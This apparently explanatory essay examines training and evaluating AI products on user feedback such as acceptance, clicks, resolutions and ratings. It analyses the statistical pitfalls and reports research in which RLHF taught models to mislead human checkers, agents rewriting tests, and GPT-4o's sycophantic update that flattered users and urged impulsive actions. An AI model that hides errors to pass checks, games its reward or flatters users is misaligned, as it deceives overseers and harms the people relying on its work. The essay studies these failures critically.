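Microsoft's engineers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two versions were really the same. Each measure therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The engineers report 12 measures for each experiment, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

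1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The true figure is probably lower because some of the measures overlap. For instance, an experiment that overstates 30-second ARC by chance will usually overstate 5-minute ARC too.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 12 measures, a p-value must be below 0.0042 to count as significant. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%, even when the measures overlap.

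| Result | p-value | Below 0.0042? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored suggestions not shown again: dismissals −22.40% | below 0.00005 | Yes |
| Gradual display off: acceptances −10.22% | 0.0002 | Yes |
| New model alone: 30-second ARC −13.27% | 0.0005 | Yes |
| New model alone: dismissals +12.24% | 0.0492 | No |
| New model with editor changes: dismissals −10.06% | 0.0453 | No |
| New model with editor changes: users who return to accept on another day +2.93% | 0.0217 | No |
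| New model with editor changes: time until display −11.00% | below 0.00005 | Yes |

The main result of the second phase, a 10.06% fall in dismissals, fails the stricter test, as Microsoft's engineers acknowledge. The 12.24% rise with the model alone also fails it, so the contrast between the two is weaker evidence for the editor's importance than it first appears. The 22.40% fall, with the model held fixed, is much stronger evidence. However, it doesn't independently confirm the 10.06% fall, because both comparisons use the same group of users. If that group happened to dismiss unusually few suggestions, both figures would be too large.

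The correction also covers only one experiment. Testing 24 candidates on 12 measures each gives 288 chances of a false positive, so the corrected threshold would be about 0.00017. The faster display and the 22.40% fall would still meet it.

Testing many measures can also make a company reject a good model. A harmless candidate has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant decline on each guardrail by chance alone. With six independent guardrails, counting the two ARC measures separately, about 14% of harmless candidates would fail at least one. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but also make real harm harder to detect. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for a claimed improvement than for a warning sign.

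Companies that pick the best-scoring of many candidate models also tend to overestimate its improvement. Suppose a company tests ten models that are all exactly as good as the current one, with a margin of error of ±7.4 percentage points on accepted suggestions. By chance, the best of the ten will on average appear to be about 5.8 percentage points better. If the company tested that model again on new users, the expected improvement would be zero.

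Microsoft's engineers chose which models to release using the same experiments that produced the published results for those models, and they warn that this can exaggerate the effects. Testing the chosen model again on new users would remove most of the bias but would take another week or two.

Checking results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive, from 5% to about 14% if a team looks at one measure five times during an experiment and stops as soon as it is significant. Microsoft's early stops were less risky because they were mainly for bad results, so a mistake could lead it to reject a good model but not to release a bad one.

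### Harms that take longer than a week

Most of Microsoft's experiments lasted at least seven days, some lasted 14, and the shortest lasted five. A week includes both working days and a weekend, but it is too short to catch a bug that surfaces a month later or to see many people gradually give up on the product.

Suppose 0.8% of users stop using the old version each week and 1.0% stop using the new one. After one week the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, and a company would need about 36,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. After half a year, 81% of the old version's users would remain but only 77% of the new one's.

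Small losses can also add up over many releases. Cursor releases a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours, so it can't test each one for a week, and it compares each only with the one before. If every release made the model 0.1% worse, no single test would be likely to detect the change, but after a month the model would be about 13% worse (0.999¹⁴⁴ = 0.87). Microsoft released far fewer versions, but it also compared each one only with its predecessor, and never tested the final model against the original three.

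A company can look for slow or accumulated harm by keeping a small random group of users on an old version for several months. Those users miss any improvements, and the comparison can reveal only harms that eventually change how people use the product.

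## When users accept work that is wrong

Users accept a suggestion based on how it looks at the time, but its value depends on whether it works later. When the suggestions that look better don't work better, training on acceptance can make a model worse while its acceptance rate rises.

### Two suggestions under one reward

Suppose a model can write two kinds of suggestion. Users accept X 40% of the time, and half of the accepted ones are correct. They accept Y 30% of the time, and 95% of the accepted ones are correct. With the simplified version of Cursor's Tab reward, the average reward is the acceptance rate minus 25%. To estimate the value of the work, count +1 for each correct suggestion that users accept and −2 for each wrong one, because somebody has to find the mistake and repair it. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted suggestions that are correct, the average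 value is

p × (q − 2 × (1 − q)) = p × (3q − 2)

| Per 1,000 suggestions shown | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 300 |
| Accepted and correct | 200 | 285 |
| Accepted and wrong | 200 | 15 |
| Average acceptance reward | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average value | −0.20 | +0.26 |

X earns a higher reward than Y, although X does more harm than good. Y would be better even if mistakes did no harm, because users end up with 285 correct suggestions rather than the 200 they get with X.

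If the model starts by writing X and Y equally often, training on acceptance will shift it towards X. By the time it writes only X, its acceptance rate has risen from 35% to 40%, and the average value of a suggestion has fallen from 0.03 to −0.20.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between true value and reward the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

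Here x is the situation, y is the output, r* is the output's true value to the developers and r̃ is the reward they train on. A gap between r* and r̃ is harmless if it is the same for every output, because the best output still gets the highest reward. It matters when r* and r̃ rank outputs differently, as they do with X and Y.

An acceptance rate can rise for good or bad reasons. Let c be the share of a model's suggestions that are correct, a the share of correct suggestions that users accept, and f the share of wrong ones that they accept. Then

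acceptance rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose 60% of suggestions are correct (c), and users accept 50% of the correct ones (a) and 40% of the wrong ones (f). Making one more suggestion in a hundred correct raises the acceptance rate by a − f, or 0.1 percentage points. Getting users to accept one more of every hundred wrong suggestions raises it by 1 − c, or 0.4 points. Hiding mistakes therefore raises the acceptance rate four times as much as avoiding them, though the result of training will also depend on which is easier to learn. If users were better at spotting mistakes and f were 10%, both changes would raise the rate equally.

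### Training a model to pass a quick check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how f changes when a model trains on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward imitates people's judgments of the model's output.

In the programming part of the study, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote solutions to difficult puzzles, each with about 34 tests. There weren't enough human ratings to build a reward from, so the researchers watched how people judged such programs and found that they mostly wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than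 true correctness did (0.49).

Ten students then judged programs written before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run the code, and were paid more for correct judgments. In the other part of the study, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, together with its argument for that answer. The researchers trained that model twice, once with a reward based on judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward based on general chatbot ratings.

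| | Programming | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +14.3 | +6.0 | +9.4 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The students hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

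Training made the programs harder to judge. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests, whereas before training they typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the students' tests but only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and was easy to identify as wrong.

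The researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment used small models that are now long outdated, and with only ten students the programming result is barely significant (p = 0.049). The students were judging solutions to puzzles that meant nothing to them. A programmer knows her own project much better, but she may spend two seconds on a suggestion instead of ten minutes. The reward stood in for human approval, so the study doesn't show what happens when a company trains on real users' clicks. It does show that a model can learn to get past human checks without anyone intending it, even when the checkers are paid to find mistakes.

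Wen and colleagues add that a company that looks through a few outputs may still miss the problem, because its own engineers can be misled in the same way.

### Acceptance, speed and the feeling of speed

Some accepted code is wrong because users accepted it without trying to judge it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* notes that developers often accept a suggestion and leave checking it for later. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that some people accept a suggestion just to see it with the editor's colours and formatting, then delete it.

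Their study tested whether the models people prefer are the ones that help them most. The 243 participants, mostly students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could, either alone or with one of seven models. Some models completed code and others answered questions in a chat window. The table gives acceptance rates for the three completion models, and time saved for each model family, combining completion and chat.

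| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Change in time per task | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |

Participants without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with a model accepted the fewest completions from CodeLlama-34b and rated it the least helpful, yet people who had it finished tasks faster than those with the smaller CodeLlama model. They mostly complained that CodeLlama-34b's completions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow.

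The evidence for this reversal is thin. The difference between 5% and 9% could be chance (p = 0.19), and so could the 64 seconds (p = 0.12). But the researchers also checked whether accepted completions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and those from the two more useful models lasted longer. In the early Copilot survey, by contrast, persistence barely correlated with how productive people felt. Persistence may be a better guide than acceptance to how much a tool helps people, though acceptance may better reflect how they feel about it.

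People can badly misjudge their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, and tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

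Their forecasts of how long each task would take were reasonably good, correlating at about 0.6 with the real times both with and without AI, but they misjudged the difference that AI made.

The trial provides little information about accepted mistakes, because these developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, most reported making major changes to its code, and the projects had strict reviewers. But it does give reason to doubt a user's satisfaction as evidence, since a reward based on whether users seemed pleased would have counted those sessions as successes.

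Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and 57 developers, and no longer found a slowdown. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for new recruits. METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger, because many developers now refuse to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

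People haven't necessarily become better at judging AI tools as the tools have improved. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed a gain of at least ten times on two or more questions. METR was able to examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

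### Twice the output and no more reverts

The best evidence that accepted AI work is mostly sound comes from a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

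The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if developers had been accepting much more faulty code. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

Reverts reflect only some errors, because someone has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, and the team notices half of these during the study and reverts one in five of those it notices. The revert rate is then 1%. If the faulty share rises to 15% but the team notices only a third of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%.

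People at this company may have been noticing less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. But automated review rose from about 19% to 84% and may have caught faults before they were merged.

Bug fixes also grew faster than the work as a whole. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer was producing 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for, or new ones in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's bug tracker. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard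 to maintain. That interpretation seems right to me, because a collapse in quality would have been hard to miss in these figures, while a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

Figures from a larger group of companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from Faros AI, which tracks engineering work at 4,000 teams with 22,000 developers. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had both grown several times faster than output. Developers who ship more code can be expected to produce more bugs, but that doesn't explain the rise in incidents per pull request. The teams weren't part of an experiment, so other changes at those companies may have contributed.

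Security flaws are especially easy to accept, because an insecure program can do everything its owner asked for. *IACDM* (2026) describes a case involving Lovable, a service that builds web applications from written descriptions. In March 2025 the security researcher Matt Palmer wrote a script to scan applications in Lovable's public showcase for a flaw. Another engineer then showed that outsiders could extract home addresses, personal debts and API keys from several of them. The people who published those applications had presumably tried them and found they worked. One case doesn't show how common such flaws are in accepted code, but no measure of acceptance or retention would have detected this one.

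### Adding tests to the reward

The most direct remedy is to run the code. A company can withhold the reward for an accepted suggestion if it doesn't compile or fails a test, and even a weak check can change which suggestions the reward favours. Suppose X and Y earn 1 for each acceptance, but −2 if a test catches a mistake in the accepted code. If the tests catch a share s of the mistakes, the total rewards per 1,000 suggestions are

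X: 400 − 600 × s

Y: 300 − 45 × s

Y earns more than X once s is above 18%, so the tests can miss four out of five mistakes and still rank the two correctly.

This only holds while s stays the same. As training continues, the model may learn to make the kinds of mistake that the tests miss, and s will fall. Wen and colleagues based their programming reward entirely on tests, and the model learnt to pass the two easy ones without solving more of the puzzles. A company therefore needs varied tests, and has to keep some out of training to check whether the others still measure the right thing. An agent that can edit files may also rewrite the tests, a risk that Wang and colleagues include in their survey.

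Code can also pass good tests and still be wrong. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real reported problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. Current agents would probably do better, because the newest model in the study dates from 2025 and the models couldn't respond to the reviewers' comments.

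Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, so at least in that benchmark it was a smaller problem than tests accepting bad work.

The main difficulty for a code completer is that half-typed code often can't be run, and the function the programmer is writing has no test yet.

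### Waiting for reverts and bug reports

A company could instead track accepted code and penalise the model when somebody later reverts it or reports a bug in it. Reverts and bug reports reflect whether the code worked in real use, including in ways nobody thought to test.

Reverts are also rare, which makes an increase hard to detect. If users revert 1% of one model's changes and a new model raises that rate by 20%, to 1.2%, a company needs about 43,000 changes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. For a measure that starts at 30%, such as acceptance, it needs fewer than 1,000 from each to have the same chance of detecting a shift of the same relative size.

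The delay also makes reverts hard to use in live training. If Cursor waited a month for them, its five-hour cycle would have produced more than 140 newer checkpoints of Composer by then, and the penalty would apply to the outputs of a model that had since been replaced. Late outcomes are better suited to offline uses, such as removing bad examples from the next supervised dataset or checking whether a grader gives low scores to code that later failed.

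It can also be hard to decide which output to penalise. A bug report describes a symptom, such as a wrong total on an invoice, but the cause may be an AI-written function, a programmer's later edit to it, or a change elsewhere that broke an assumption both relied on. Code in an abandoned project never gets a bug report, so a company that treats the absence of reports as success will rate that code highly even if it is faulty.

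### Asking an expert

Experts can find some of these faults early if the company gives them a random sample of accepted outputs and enough time to examine each one. The sample has to be random because one chosen from complaints would only include mistakes that users noticed.

A fairly small audit can be informative. If experts check 400 accepted suggestions and find that 10% are wrong, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. But experts miss things too, and they disagree about what is good enough. METR also gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they would have accepted only 68%. METR treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. This adjustment corrects for general strictness, but the results are still less informative when reviewers would disagree about the same code.

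METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the change. This is a more demanding standard than passing tests because it includes readability and the project's conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark built around this standard. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and defined what they would merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's written criteria, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

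The developers spent over 40 hours on each task, so 100 tasks would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. This is practical for a test that a company runs on every serious candidate, but far too slow for scoring millions of live suggestions.

Counting the changes that people actually merge would take much less work, but merge decisions often involve less judgment than METR's maintainers applied. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. About 80% of ordinary pull requests there had a human reviewer other than the author,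 and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, but the human-review rate fell below 30% for people running fleets of agents.

Merging a change without review, like pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, is weak evidence that the code is correct. A company that rewards its agent for merged changes may therefore end up training it on a user's quick glance or another model's approval.

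### Fast signals and slow ones

The signals that arrive soonest tend to be the ones that say least about correctness.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Seconds | Any fault the user doesn't see at once |
| Retained code | Seconds to minutes | Faults that appear only in use |
| Compiling and tests | Seconds to minutes | Behaviour without a test, poor readability |
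| Expert audit | Days | Faults that need real use to appear |
| Reverts and bug reports | Days to months | Faults that nobody finds or traces |

Collecting more of a fast signal, such as user acceptance, doesn't make it more accurate. A million acceptance records would almost certainly rank X above Y, but an expert audit of just 100 accepted suggestions of each kind would be enough to reverse that ranking. The experts would find about 50 correct suggestions for X and 95 for Y, with margins of error of roughly 10 and 4 percentage points.

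Those 200 verdicts couldn't train the model by themselves, because they cover only a few of users' situations. Training needs feedback on a very wide range of code, and only the fast signals provide it. It is sensible to train on the fast signals and use the slow one to correct them. If an audit shows that half of the accepted suggestions of one kind are wrong, the company can reduce the reward for that kind of suggestion, or rewrite its grader's instructions to fail them.

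The correction becomes outdated as the model changes. Wang and colleagues argue that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other during training and develop shared blind spots instead of removing them. An audit of last month's model can't reveal a fault that the current model has only just learnt to hide, so the company has to keep auditing fresh samples. It also has to decide how many updates to make between audits. Cursor could make more than 30 updates to Composer in a week, and if an early update taught the model to hide errors, a weekly audit would detect this only after all the later updates had reinforced it.

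## Training on clicks, resolved cases and returning users

A company that trains a model to write advertisements, answer customers or keep someone company relies even more on how people respond, because it can't check outputs the way a code editor often can, by compiling a suggestion or running tests. These models can also influence the responses used to score them, because a persuasive or flattering reply may change what a person wants or believes.

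### Clicks on advertisements

Meta offers Facebook's advertisers a tool that suggests variations of their ad text, which they can choose from or edit. Meta first trained the model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to imitate sample rewrites by contractors and a larger language model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained it on clicks.

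The measure was the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. This depends on the picture and the audience as well as the words, so the researchers used old tests in which advertisers had changed only the text. Each test gave them pairs of texts, with the one that drew more clicks marked as preferred. They trained a reward model, r, to give each text a score, so that the chance of text a beating text b is

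σ( r(a) − r(b) )

where σ is the same function as in DPO. A score difference of 1 means that a should win 73% of the time. The researchers also tried training a reward model to predict the click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

They then used PPO, the method in the RLinf experiment, to maximise

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text and y is the model's version. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, so the second term keeps them from moving too far. The researchers added the third term because the model tended to write too much.

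In early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or the imitating one for ten weeks. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with the new model, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a range of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests they preferred its output.

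Jiang and colleagues at Meta acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to make a good training signal. More clicks can still mean fewer sales. For example, if 100,000 views of the old text bring 3,100 clicks and 5% of those people buy something, there are 155 sales. If the new text brings 3,300 clicks but only 4.5% buy, because some people are merely curious, sales fall to about 149. The study shows that the model got better at attracting clicks, but it doesn't report purchases, so it is unclear whether the new text was worth more to the advertisers.

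### Replies that support staff adopt

Airbnb trains its customer-support model on feedback from its support staff, who see the model's suggested replies before the customer does. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 40 support staff handled more than 5,000 cases. For each case, the model proposed two replies. The employee marked which was better and by how much, recorded whether they would use it and why, rated the help articles it was based on, and added any that were missing. Each person did this for about 11 cases a day and was no less productive than colleagues who didn't.

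Airbnb previously had people label old conversations in spreadsheets, and a model update took three months. The new method cut this to weeks. After training on the new labels, the model's score for factual accuracy and following company policy rose from 0.851 to 0.882, and staff adopted 4.5% more of its replies. Training on the old kind of labels had raised the score only to 0.868. However, the test cases came from the new system, which may have favoured the model trained on that system's labels.

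A smaller experiment at Airbnb gives direct evidence of the effect of training on preference alone. The researchers measured helpfulness mainly with models that predict what support staff would prefer. They scored citation correctness by comparing the help articles the model cited with those a person had cited. If the model cites articles a and b and the person cites a, c and d, they share one of the four different articles cited, so the score is 0.25.

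| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Replies that staff clearly preferred | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Replies that staff clearly preferred and adopted | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferred replies made the model seem 10% more helpful but made its citations 11% worse. When the model was trained only on preferred replies that staff also adopted, the gain in helpfulness was about two-thirds smaller, but the citations were better than before training.

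Adoption improved correctness here, probably because an employee who adopts a reply knows the company's policies and is responsible for what she sends to the customer. When she only chooses between two replies, she can prefer one just because it reads better. Adoption and other forms of acceptance are more informative when they come from an expert who is responsible for the result.

Even so, adoption shows what the employee thought of a reply, not whether it solved the customer's problem. Zhao and colleagues leave customer satisfaction and time to resolution for later work.

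### When silence counts as a solution

Fin, a customer-service agent made by the software company Intercom, answers customers without an employee checking its replies first. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each case that Fin resolves. According to Fin's pricing page, a case counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or if she doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. The case therefore counts as resolved even if a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person. If she returns to the same conversation later, Intercom removes the charge.

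A case can count as resolved even if an employee helps, as long as the customer didn't ask for one. Intercom had told customers otherwise at an event and corrected itself in a forum thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. In another thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a business customer called "assumed resolution" a misnomer and said its own rate of confirmed resolutions was close to 30%, after filtering out customers whose requests Fin couldn't handle.

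Intercom's AI chief, Fergal Reid, calls a case a hard resolution if the customer confirms it was resolved and a soft resolution if the customer goes silent. He said on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that there are only about 30% to 40% as many hard resolutions as soft ones, so most of the cases counted as successes for Fin are unconfirmed. Many of the silent customers presumably got their answer, but the log doesn't show which ones gave up.

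Reid said Intercom has to avoid "building a deflection machine", one that gets rid of customers without helping them. It A/B tests every new model and checks that soft resolutions rise without a fall in hard ones. He also said that the ratio between them should stay roughly constant, which is a stricter test, as this invented example shows:

| Per 1,000 conversations | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
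| Customer confirms | 200 | 200 |
| Customer leaves without replying | 500 | 560 |
| Customer asks for more help | 300 | 240 |
| Counted as resolved | 70% | 76% |
| Silent cases per confirmed case | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The new model resolves 60 more cases by Intercom's definition, which would earn the company another $59.40. Hard resolutions haven't fallen, so the model passes the first check. But all 60 cases are silent, and the rising ratio is the only sign that those customers may have given up.

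Hard resolutions can also misrepresent the quality of an answer. Intercom found that customers confirm more answers when Fin takes longer to reply, perhaps because they think it has worked harder. A model that writes long answers can therefore look better just because it is slower. Customers may also thank Fin for an answer that turns out to be wrong.

Intercom trains Fin offline, whereas Cursor trains Composer on live interactions with users. Reid said offline training is fast enough because customer service changes from month to month rather than day to day. Intercom trained a model to predict whether an answer would resolve a customer's question, and uses the prediction as one part of the reward in RL. The reward also depends on the answer's length, its number of bullet points and other language models' judgments of it. The model that finds relevant help articles learns more directly from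 the conversations in which customers said their question was resolved.

The results are good by Intercom's own measures. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when Intercom replaced a general model with its own Apex 1.0. That gain was unusually large, since in Fin's published benchmarks the model's resolution rate was only 2.8% above those of the best general models it was compared with. Fin's page on the current model, Apex 2.0, reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (statements the model made up). These two figures are better evidence than the resolution rate, because neither improves when a customer leaves without replying.

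### Secrets that raise no alert

An alert system, like a filter that hides suggestions, gets no feedback from users on what it doesn't show them. GitHub scans code for secrets, such as passwords and API keys, that programmers have published by accident. Programmers can dismiss a false alarm, but they have no alert to respond to when the scanner misses a password.

GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* explains that the company wants few false alarms because its older pattern-matching method often flooded security teams with them. That method also struggled with ordinary passwords, which have no fixed format. *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a step GitHub added later, in which a language model looks at how the code uses a suspicious value. GitHub reports that its newest classifier raised "weighted acceptance" by 11.5% and cut the median scan time by 86%.

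A higher acceptance rate doesn't show that a scanner finds more secrets. Suppose some code contains 1,000 real passwords. One scanner raises 1,500 alerts, of which 900 are real, and another raises 700, of which 600 are real. If programmers judge every alert correctly, they accept 60% of the first scanner's alerts and 86% of the second's, but the first misses only 100 passwords while the second misses 400. A company that trained on these responses would push its scanner to raise fewer alerts. To measure the misses, it has to plant test secrets or have people search a random sample of the code that the scanner didn't flag.

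### Companions and longer conversations

Makers of companion apps have often treated more conversation as success, because conversation is the product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs such an app, trained a reward model on its conversation logs without asking anyone for labels. The chatbot, based on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, wrote several candidate replies, and the app discarded those the reward model scored poorly, without changing the chatbot's weights.

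Chai tested this on groups of 10,000 new users a day. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. The researchers next aimed to retrain both models on each new batch of conversations. In 2024 the company reported that alternating between three fairly small models could match or beat a much larger one on engagement and retention.

Neither metric measures whether the conversations benefited users. People may talk for longer because they enjoy it, because the chatbot keeps asking questions, or because they are lonely and find it hard to stop. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how the companies make money from engagement. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion services to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal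 thoughts.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of training on user feedback involved GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT. GPT-4o was a general model, but OpenAI trained it on the same kind of signal that many product-feedback loops use. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

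OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the influence of the company's main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total, the rewards are

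honest: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering: 0.4 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The flattering answer ranks first once w, the weight on the ratings, is above one-third. Below that, the ratings can still improve the model in other ways, so a team that gradually raises w may see only benefits until the ranking suddenly reverses.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests tracked time spent with the model and thumbs ratings, according to the newsletter Interconnects. The ratings were also part of the reward, so, as with Composer, the tests weren't independent evidence.

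Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI admits that it had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone. It released the model because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong (FXStreet, 2025). By contrast, when Microsoft compared two early Copilot candidates, it trusted its staff over the A/B test.

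OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix, then began restoring the old version three days after the release. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers.

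### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a model trained on preferences will agree more often with false claims. They assume an ideal form of training that multiplies the probability of each response by e^(s × r), where r is its reward and s is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the original model agrees with a false claim a share p of the time, the trained model agrees

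p × m₁ ÷ ( p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ )

of the time. Here m₁ is the average of e^(s × r) over responses that agree, and m₀ is the average over responses that correct the user. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

With weak training, the outcome nearly always depends on which kind of response has the higher average reward. With strong training, a few very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose the model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and every correction earns 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0, and the tenth is charming enough to earn 5. Agreeing responses therefore average 0.5, and weak training (s = 0.1) lowers the rate of agreement to 19.4%. Strong training (s = 1) raises it to 59%. A company that checks its model after a little training could see sycophancy falling and wrongly expect it to keep falling.

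The effect of training also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it had agreed 1% of the time, the same strong training would raise this to only 5.5%, because there would be few agreeing responses to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreeing with a user's mistake earns a higher reward than correcting it. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward for 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

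They trace the bias to the people who compare responses. They suspect it is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, product feedback is especially risky, since users nearly always judge answers to their own questions.

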